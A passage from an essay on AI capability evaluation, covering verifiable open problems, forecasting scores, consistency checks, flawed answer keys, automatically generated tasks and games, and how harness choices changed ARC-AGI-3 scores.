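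METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR still measures task length in hours of human work, but the lengths of these tasks are estimates, which increasingly take the place of timing people as they do the work.

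### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, shows how people can check an answer they failed to find for decades. It concerns functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). A function's Jacobian determinant describes how much the function stretches areas or volumes near a given point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the function has an inverse of the same kind, (u, v) → (u − v², v). According to the conjecture, such an inverse exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number at every point.

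A single function can refute the Jacobian conjecture if it has a constant determinant and sends two different inputs to the same output, because it then has no inverse. By July 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Fable had found such a function in three dimensions, so the conjecture also fails in every higher dimension. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Both properties matter for a test. If brute force worked, success would mostly reflect the amount of computing power used.

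The unit distance problem was harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. A computer can count the pairs in any one arrangement, but the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and people had to read the proof to check it. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

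Proof checkers can take over much of that reading. In Lean, the most widely used one in recent AI work, a person writes a proof as code and the software confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but a subtle mistake here would mean that the proof does not establish the conjecture.

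A solution to an open problem is strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have copied the answer from its training data and no human score limits how well it can do. But a handful of solved problems can't serve as a measurement scale. Companies publicise their successes, so outsiders rarely learn how many other problems a model attempted. Nobody knows in advance how difficult an open problem is, and some may have stayed open because few people tried the right approach. Failure is even less informative, since the statement the model was trying to prove may be false.

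### Records with no known ceiling

Some problems allow better and better answers rather than a single one that is right or wrong. For example, mathematicians have long competed to find elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and the interesting solutions are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point crosses the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another such solution. Drawing more lines through known solutions eventually produces all the rest. This curve has rank 1 because one starting solution is enough. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 starting solutions that can't be derived from one another.

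The record rank for an elliptic curve stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to 29. AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Each figure is a minimum, because a computer can confirm that the listed solutions lie on the curve and are independent, but the curve may have other independent solutions that nobody has found. Mathematicians also don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

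The models' contribution to this apparent acceleration, from one step in eighteen years to three in four months, is hard to measure. The new searches also depended on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, on computing power, and on the people who directed them. Isolating the models' contribution would require giving a similar team the same computers and the same number of weeks without AI. The steps may also be unequal, with 31 to 32 perhaps much harder than 29 to 30.

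Making more attempts also raises the chance of setting a record, for the same reason that ten independent copies of a model are more likely to solve a problem than one. The record shows only the best of these attempts. That is enough for a mathematician who wants the curve, but an evaluator comparing two models also needs to know how many attempts each one made.

### Questions that the future will settle

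In a forecasting test, a model estimates how likely an event is, such as a rise in a country's interest rate by a certain date, and its forecast is scored once the outcome is known. Nobody knows the answer when the model responds, so it can't be in the training data. ForecastBench, a test of this kind that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly draws new questions from prediction markets and from data series such as economic statistics. In its first results, experienced human forecasters did better than the best models, which are now long out of date.

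The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. No forecaster, however intelligent, can avoid the first term, because the event itself is uncertain. A system can therefore beat every human forecaster and still have a score well above zero, and no one can say how close that score is to the best possible.

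Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always forecasts 70% while the other always forecasts 60%. The better model's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while chance shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The advantage would reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 340 independent questions. Real evaluations need more because their questions are often related, as when several depend on the same election.

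A model with internet access can also do well by repeating the price on a prediction market, so a fair test would include a simple program that does only this, as a control. Forecasts also take time to check. Leading models are released only a few months apart, so the answer to a question about 2030 will arrive long after people have stopped using the tested model.

### Contradictions as proof of error

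Evaluators can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this by asking for two answers that should be related by a logical rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any person. The engine estimates who is winning in each position, and no grandmaster can reliably judge whether its estimates are right. But some positions that look different are equivalent. If one swaps the colours and mirrors the board, the player to move has the same prospects. On a board with no pawns and no castling rights, even a quarter turn changes nothing, because the remaining pieces move alike in every direction. The researchers found pairs of equivalent positions where the engine rated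 the same player as winning in one and losing in the other.

Such pairs also set a minimum for the size of the error. If the engine gives a player an 80% chance of winning on one board and 20% on its equivalent, at least one estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points or more. If a system contradicts itself on 10% of pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all its answers are wrong.

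The approach also works on forecasts, and it gives results immediately. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would move up and down over the years, although a record time for a race can only fall. In a third experiment, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The rule that an extra felony should not help a defendant get bail is a judgement about fairness rather than a law of logic, but few people would dispute it.

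Passing any number of these checks does not prove that a system is right. An engine that calls every position even would pass all the chess tests and be useless. The checks also detect only violations of rules that someone has written down, and a system that makes the same error on both boards passes. They are most useful for refuting a claim that a superhuman system is reliable, because one clear contradiction is enough and people can verify it themselves.

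### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can still write answer keys for problems at the limit of their ability, but they make more mistakes on these. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from researchers in theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right speciality could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many are variations on recent papers, changed so that the published answer no longer applies. One requires calculating a property of a black hole in four dimensions that an earlier paper had calculated in five. Adapting the calculation took one of that paper's authors about a day.

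The same formula can appear in many equivalent forms, so Chandra and colleagues gave the agents specific values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers. This made grading automatic and guessing nearly impossible. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3 per answer. Without web access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 92%. Most agents scored only slightly lower without web access, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature.

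Several answers that the graders first marked wrong were right, and Astra had exposed errors in the experts' solutions. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions and accepted every convention the agents had used. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded existing physics benchmarks, found broken evaluations and concluded that the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated.

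Errors in an answer key limit the score a system can get. If 4% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 96% and looks no better than one that makes real mistakes. Correcting the key is also risky, because graders have more reason to recheck answers that disagree with it, so an answer that repeats the expert's mistake may go unnoticed. With numbers this hard to guess, the model is unlikely to repeat the expert's mistake unless both relied on the same faulty paper.

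A correct number also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 derivation problems, makes this objection to purely numerical grading. Some of the problems require a model to reproduce a published result, and the others change the theoretical conditions. Derivations test more of what physicists do, but someone has to judge the arguments.

### The pull towards what can be checked

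Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite near-perfect scores on the calculations. They attribute this to how physicists work. A physicist first constructs a theory, then asks the right questions about it, and only then turns those questions into calculations with checkable answers.

*TasteVal* (2026) is meant to measure an earlier stage, the choice of experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, people and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for all of them. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand,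 and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

*TasteVal* compares a model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, with 24 experts and eight tasks, each best attempt is the best of about three, and a larger group might well have included someone better. The comparison also excludes experts working with a model, which is how much research is now done. Even so, the benchmark shows that judgement can be measured to some extent when good judgement leads to a measurable result.

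When a task has no objective check, evaluators have to rely on people's opinions. Models did worse on such tasks in METR's November update. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results usefully qualify the time horizon, but human graders are still limited by what people can check. If a model proposed an evaluation so unfamiliar that the staff couldn't see its value, they would mark it as useless.

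Developers use the same kinds of checks for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best when software can check whether an answer is right, and it has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics. The abilities that are easiest to test have therefore improved most, so automatically graded tests will tend to overstate how capable a model is at everything else. METR acknowledges this problem and reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

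*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the difference using data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. For the same models, time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the horizons from Epoch AI's capability index, and because everyday requests may be vague or impossible in a way that METR's tasks are not. They still suggest that a time horizon of a week does not guarantee that a model can do a week of ordinary work.

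In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solved problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Counting solved problems was a fair way to follow progress when people wrote the proofs, because those proofs usually brought new ideas that others could use. A machine's proof may settle a question without improving anyone's understanding.

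The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians published in June, rests on a similar view. Universiteit Leiden (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who supports the declaration: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, worries in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that publicity about AI milestones gives people a distorted picture of what mathematicians are trying to do.

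The objection is stronger when solved problems are used to measure progress in mathematics than when they are used to measure what a model can do. The Jacobian counterexample shows that the search with Fable found something generations of mathematicians had not, whether or not anyone learned much from it. To test whether a model can also help mathematicians understand more, an evaluator could check whether those who read its proof can then solve related problems that they couldn't solve before. That would take months and many willing mathematicians, while Lean can check a proof in minutes.

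## Searching for abilities nobody thought to test

Test designers can only test for abilities they think of, so some researchers have software invent the tests. In one approach, a language model keeps proposing new tasks for another model to attempt. In others, programs build virtual worlds or write new games.

### A model that invents tasks

When a new model comes out, people try whatever occurs to them and remember the surprises. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, hand this job to a language model. Their system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), has a "scientist" that invents tasks and a "subject" that attempts them. One model can play both parts. The system repeats these steps:

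1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, which at the start are trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!".
2. It proposes a new kind of task by writing a short program with two examples, instructions and a scoring rule. If code can't check the answers, the program asks GPT-4o to judge them.
3. The subject tries the task. The scientist sees the result and can revise the task up to five times to fix errors or change the difficulty.
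4. The software looks up the five most similar tasks found so far, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the software discards it.
5. The software records a task as a success if the subject passes at least 60% of its attempts, and otherwise as a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 tasks, which the software sorted into 25 groups. The tasks include logic puzzles, debugging, poetry, contract drafting and recipes. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the possible tasks.

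The most convincing discoveries are failures on easy tasks. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It was also asked to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but didn't make the replacement.

The successes are weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved a variant of Einstein's riddle, a puzzle about the residents of five houses, with 17 clues that they couldn't find online. But the puzzle printed in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the version that *Life International* published in 1962, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. GPT-4o also passed a task in which it had to describe a solid object from its outlines. Taken literally, the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5,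 so no object fits both. The answer that passed was a pyramid with a height of 3 and a "total height" of 5.

Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand because they found no automatic way to recognise surprising results. People they recruited online called about 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and the model's predictions of what would surprise people were unreliable.

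### Can the judge be trusted?

Participants in the same survey, who all had experience with language models, considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and suited to the ability they were meant to measure. The software's verdicts on answers matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. This score combines the share of answers the software passed that people also passed with the share of answers people passed that the software also passed.

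A lenient judge gets a high score on the ordinary form of F1 when most answers are good. If people had passed three quarters of the answers, a judge that passed everything would also have scored 0.86. The automatic scoring passed about 89% of the tasks, including all 41 in the legal group.

More worryingly, as tasks got harder, the success rate according to people fell steeply, while the rate according to the software hardly changed. Participants may have caused some of this gap by misjudging the hardest tasks, since they had at most two minutes for each. Either way, the scores are least reliable for difficult tasks, where an unexpected ability would be most interesting. The software also rejected some correct answers, such as 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

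Lu and colleagues suggest building a better judge and recommend using ACD alongside existing tests, not in place of them.

### XLand

The rules of a generated game determine the score, so no judge is needed. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A program assembles each world from tiles and ramps and adds coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. It builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something. In hide and seek, one player's goal is "I see my opponent" and the other's is "my opponent doesn't see me". A player earns reward for every moment its goal is true.

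About 200 such relations are enough for more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Because the goals are logical formulas, Stooke and colleagues could calculate how much two of them differ:

distance = (combinations of relations for which only one goal gives a reward) / (all possible combinations)

For example, one goal might be to hold the purple sphere, and another to hold the purple sphere while standing near the yellow one. These two relations can be true or false in four combinations. The first goal gives a reward in two of them and the second in one, so the goals disagree in one of the four and the distance between them is 0.25. Stooke and colleagues used distances like this to keep the tasks for tuning the training process different from those in the final test.

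They estimated a game's difficulty from the share of combinations in which nobody gets a reward, which is half for the first goal and three quarters for the second. This estimate ignores obstacles in the world, such as a maze around the sphere. To vary those obstacles too, they took worlds from different stages of a process that changed the worlds as an agent learned to find objects in them.

The final test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven kinds of co-player. Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score on each game by the best score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve, rather than by a human baseline. They then compared agents from their worst games up to their median game. One agent counted as better only if it did at least as well at every point in that range and better somewhere in it, so an agent could not make up for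 complete failures by excelling at a few games.

Their final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never seen in training. This is a low bar, however, because fulfilling the goal for a single moment is enough to earn some reward.

The number of games also overstates their variety. All 10³⁷ are built from the same few kinds of relation, and the player always knows its own goal, so no game tests whether an agent can work out what it is supposed to do. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) had warned in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that any practical benchmark must restrict its set of environments and that this restriction introduces a bias. It is also hard to tell which ability an automatically generated task requires, so Stooke and colleagues added 42 tasks written by hand.

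### Games invented by a language model

Language models can write game rules that don't come from a fixed vocabulary. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent and program 1,000 two-player games. In one, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. A prime number scores its own value, while any other number also gives the opponent points based on its factors.

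Each game needs an opponent that is neither too weak nor unbeatable. Verma and colleagues trained a program on each game by having it play against itself, and saved four versions during training. They had these versions play one another, picked the pair with the most one-sided results, and made the loser the opponent for language models. If no version beat another more than 80% of the time, they dropped the game. The winners beat the chosen opponents in 91% of matches on average, which shows, without human testing, that the games are winnable.

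Together with checks for bugs and endless games, this left 126 of the 1,000 games. In these games, o1 won 36% of its matches and GPT-4o won 9%. o1 lost most matches in games it had invented, which is good evidence that a model can write tests it can't pass. Both models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

To check for novelty, Verma and colleagues ran the games through software that detects plagiarised code. The typical game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match in the set, compared with 0.72 for a sample of plagiarised programs. This shows that the games differ from one another, but they could still resemble games already on the internet. ARC-AGI-3's designers, by contrast, also rejected ideas that resembled existing video games. Verma and colleagues inspected ten of the games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in every one. However, if a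 tenth of the games were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty game about 35% of the time.

The filters also changed what the benchmark measures. Number games rose from 20% of the games to 37%. Combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules for winning are harder to program. When GPT-4o replaced o1 as the game writer, only ten of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. Verma and colleagues expect better models to write harder and more varied games, and this comparison supports that, although it covers only two models.

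### Novel games and the AI GameStore

A game can have new rules without requiring anything new of the player, so *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines a game as novel if the player doesn't know some of its rules, objects or goals at first, or if these change during play. A new level of a familiar game doesn't qualify. The games should also be easy for ordinary people to learn, and different enough from one another to require different kinds of knowledge, such as physics in one and other players' intentions in another.

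A game stops being novel in this sense as soon as players, or the developers of models, become familiar with it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should keep producing new games, for example by changing the rules of existing ones or combining them. They would score a system by how much practice it needs to reach a given level, and have people check that every game is playable.

A related team, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), built a first version in *AI GameStore*. They took popular, highly rated games from the bestseller charts of Apple's App Store and the games platform Steam, kept those that a language model classified as suitable, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions. A person then played each version and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make, and 90 of the 100 games remain private.

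The team compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. Because models respond slowly, the software paused the game every second to let them choose their next moves. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8% of the median human score.

That figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to failures. Suppose a model gets 30% of the human score on 65 games and the minimum of 1% on the other 35. Its ordinary average is about 20%, but its geometric mean is 9%. The actual results were similar. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10% to 30% of the human level on the rest. They did about as badly on games where timing matters little, so slow reactions probably weren't the main cause.

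The models seemed weakest at memory, planning and working out hidden rules, but few of the games test memory or the ability to work out rules. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the games an average demand of 0.2 for memory and 0.5 for working out rules. The models also received a description of each game, so most of the games are hardly novel by the 2025 definition. The team recruited two students to invent variants, such as one where a cat can leave its platform to chase a mouse once it sees the mouse, but didn't use these variants in the comparison. The newest models in the study are from late 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed since then, as it has on ARC-AGI-3.

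### Blind spots of the proposer

Lu and colleagues showed how much a search depends on the model that proposes the tasks by running ACD with different pairs of models:

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first and third runs examined the same subject, but Claude proposed far more exotic tasks, on topics such as quantum-inspired biology and languages for alien species. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles explored similar areas each time, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a stable "capability signature" of the model. The runs would also look consistent if the scientist overlooked the same abilities every time. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which helps only if they don't all overlook the same things.

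They probably all share some oversights. GPT-4o's 25 groups resemble a list of school subjects, jobs and hobbies. None concerns an ability peculiar to machines, such as detecting a change to one's own activations or coordinating with a copy of oneself. This is probably because language models learn from human writing and ACD has the scientist give each task an "estimated human difficulty". The AI GameStore has the same limitation by design, since every game in it is adapted from one that people enjoy. ACD also covers only text tasks with a single answer, so it can't find abilities that appear over many steps.

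### From tasks to abilities

Even a complete list of tasks would not identify the abilities behind them. ACD groups tasks mainly by how similar their descriptions are, and GPT-4o then names each group. The largest group, with 185 tasks, combines creative writing, logic puzzles and computation. GPT-4o may have got the sum wrong and forgotten the cat because it lost track of a series of steps both times, but the wording of the two tasks can't show this. Factor analysis instead groups tasks by whether the same test-takers succeed at them.

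Lu and colleagues gave all 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. It did worse than GPT-4o in almost every group, especially on tasks with several steps, and came closest in creative writing. This result is only mildly reassuring, because almost any reasonable set of tasks would rank these two models in that order. A stronger check would be to test whether success on half of the tasks in a group predicts success on the other half, or on an existing benchmark of the same ability. Lu and colleagues didn't do this, so their human survey supports the individual tasks and scores but not the abilities named in the group labels.

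The AI GameStore team plans to use measurement layouts or ADeLe's demand ratings to connect its games to abilities. To study a single failure, a researcher could use the kind of controls that Animal-AI borrowed from animal experiments. For the forgotten cat, the researcher would change one thing at a time (the number of instructions, their order or the sentence) and record which change makes GPT-4o succeed.

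## Deciding what counts as the system under test

An experiment like that has to keep everything else the same, including the harness (the software around the model). Unlike a person taking a test, a language model has no memory beyond what the harness sends it with each request, so whoever writes the harness decides what the model remembers. Evaluators also set the model's budget and number of attempts, and each of these choices can change the score.

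The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games without instructions. In 2026, ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about how much memory a fair test should provide, and the choice changed one model's score by 37 percentage points.

### A leaderboard without a harness

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, it announced that models would be run without a harness for official scores. It wanted to test models as it had tested people at its test centre, with no knowledge of the games, no advice on strategy and no tools. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a future general system will not need "task-specific external handholding".

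An early experiment seemed to support this decision. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games, so the harness apparently did carry over to one new game and failed on another. The benefit of a harness is therefore unpredictable, which is a good reason to keep harnesses out of comparisons between models, but these results don't show that the benefit is limited to familiar games.

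"No harness" was also only loosely true, because a program still had to show the model each grid, carry out its reply and select how much of the conversation to keep. The prompt stated that a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes. When Opus 4.8 was released in May, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite such notes explicitly. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to its posts collected under *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8's record score of 1.5% therefore came from a slightly different test than the earlier models' scores.

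### Two settings

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the two models, which had each scored below 0.5%. After reading it, OpenAI began investigating its models' low scores. In July, it reported that much of the confusion in its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from two features of ARC Prize's software.

First, the software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, the software dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one per cell, so Sol could look back at no more than about 42 grids.

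OpenAI wrote its own version, which kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. OpenAI also uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the two settings moved Sol from far below the average tester to fairly close.

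OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its report doesn't show how much each contributed. Sol's 38.3% also doesn't show that it had overtaken Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI claimed this. Opus 5's 30.2% came from the private games, on which Sol had scored 7.8% with the original software. Scores on the public and private games can't be reliably converted into each other. ARC Prize described the private games as harder than the public ones in its launch paper, but describes them as easier in its current testing policy.

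Even 38.3% wasn't the most that Sol could achieve, since it scored 100% on the same games with the Tycho software.

### Memory and outside help

OpenAI argues that a test which withholds ordinary memory measures the test software. People at the test centre remembered why they had pressed a button. If they had forgotten their reasons after each move and kept only a list of moves and a few notes, they would presumably have done much worse, and nobody would have attributed that to low intelligence. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the original software tested Sol under conditions it was not trained for.

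ARC Prize argues that a harness can contain the solution. If engineers tell a model to map the level, list its guesses and test them one at a time, they have done part of the thinking. If every company uses its own harness, a difference in scores may come from the harnesses.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because software can give a model its own earlier reasoning without adding anyone else's. Chollet made this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

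The line is easy to apply to the two settings but harder to apply to good general advice, which isn't specific to any game but still comes from a person. It also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step. Researchers first applied it to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. The paper predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will follow the same path. Once a company has moved a technique behind its own interface, the model's leaderboard score includes its effect, so what counts as the model depends partly on where the company puts its code. ARC Prize acknowledges that it can't see what tools a model uses behind that interface.

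### GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own settings, which in this case preserve reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The table shows the score and total cost on the private games by reasoning effort, which is how much the model is set to reason before it replies.

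| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With the Standard harness, reducing reasoning effort from max to medium lowered Astra's score by 24 points. With the adapter, it made almost no difference, and Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The extra thinking on each turn probably mostly made up for thoughts the model had lost since the turn before. The table also shows that lower effort can cost more, because Astra needed more actions to finish a game and every action meant another paid request. Where Astra solved the same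 game at the same effort with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports, including one that TNW has since acknowledged as its own error, mistakenly compare this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from ARC Prize's own harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

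ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately and promises to label each result, because the harnesses measure different things. But the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, so Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% appear in the same column.

The harness can also change which model ranks first. The scores below are from Faisal, except for Claude Fable 5.2's second score, which is from the table without labels and was presumably obtained with the adapter.

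| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three models are 31 points apart with the Standard harness and less than 3 points apart with the adapter. The Standard harness probably tests an additional skill, deciding what to write down for later, and Fable seems to be better at it. That skill matters to someone who wants to know how a model copes with little support. A customer who will use the company's own settings learns more from the second column.

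### When the whole agent takes the test

NVIDIA changed more than two settings. In August, it reported that its research system AVO, with Claude Opus 5 as the model, had completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. ARC Prize's result for the same model was about 30%. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, and AVO once worked on that task for seven days without a break. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what it has tried. A supervisor component watches for signs that the main agent is repeating itself without making progress and suggests another approach.

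NVIDIA warns against treating the 70-point difference as AVO's contribution. The two tests used different games and different reasoning settings, and anyone can study the public games. AVO wasn't made for ARC-AGI-3, but NVIDIA adapted its connection to the games and took some of the design from VISTA, a harness that had already completed them. VISTA is a closer comparison because it used the same model on the same games. AVO needed 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542. However, the two systems still differ in memory, in how they present the grid to the model, and in many other ways.

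Strands Agents reports a similar result to NVIDIA's, 99.95% for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness whose code is public. Both companies make harnesses, so they have an interest in showing that harnesses matter. Still, the results are good evidence that 30% greatly understated what Opus 5 could contribute to a well-designed system, at least on the public games.

Evaluators can find out how much a harness contributes by running it with a weaker model, or with none. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that contains no language model. It splits each picture into objects, records every state it has reached and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. On the three private games of the 2025 preview, with a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels. An agent that used the language model GPT-4.1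 to write code completed 5, and random moves completed 6.

The language model was probably not the only reason the agent lost to random moves. The contest allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, but the agent managed only about 4,000 because each action had to wait for GPT-4.1's reply. The graph program completed 12 levels in the official contest, compared with the 16 it typically reached in later full-length runs. Rudakov and colleagues trace the shortfall to a programming error, unrelated to the method they wanted to test, that made the program restart games over and over.

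### An individual or a population?

The dispute arises from the question of whether a model is an individual, a population or something else, which Sühr and colleagues consider unsettled. Benchmarks usually treat a model as an individual with one score. Some opinion research treats it as a population and compares the spread of its answers with the spread among people. Other studies produce a population by instructing one model to play many personas. Sühr and colleagues accept that the right choice may depend on the purpose, but they want researchers to justify it, since a test can't be calibrated without a defined population.

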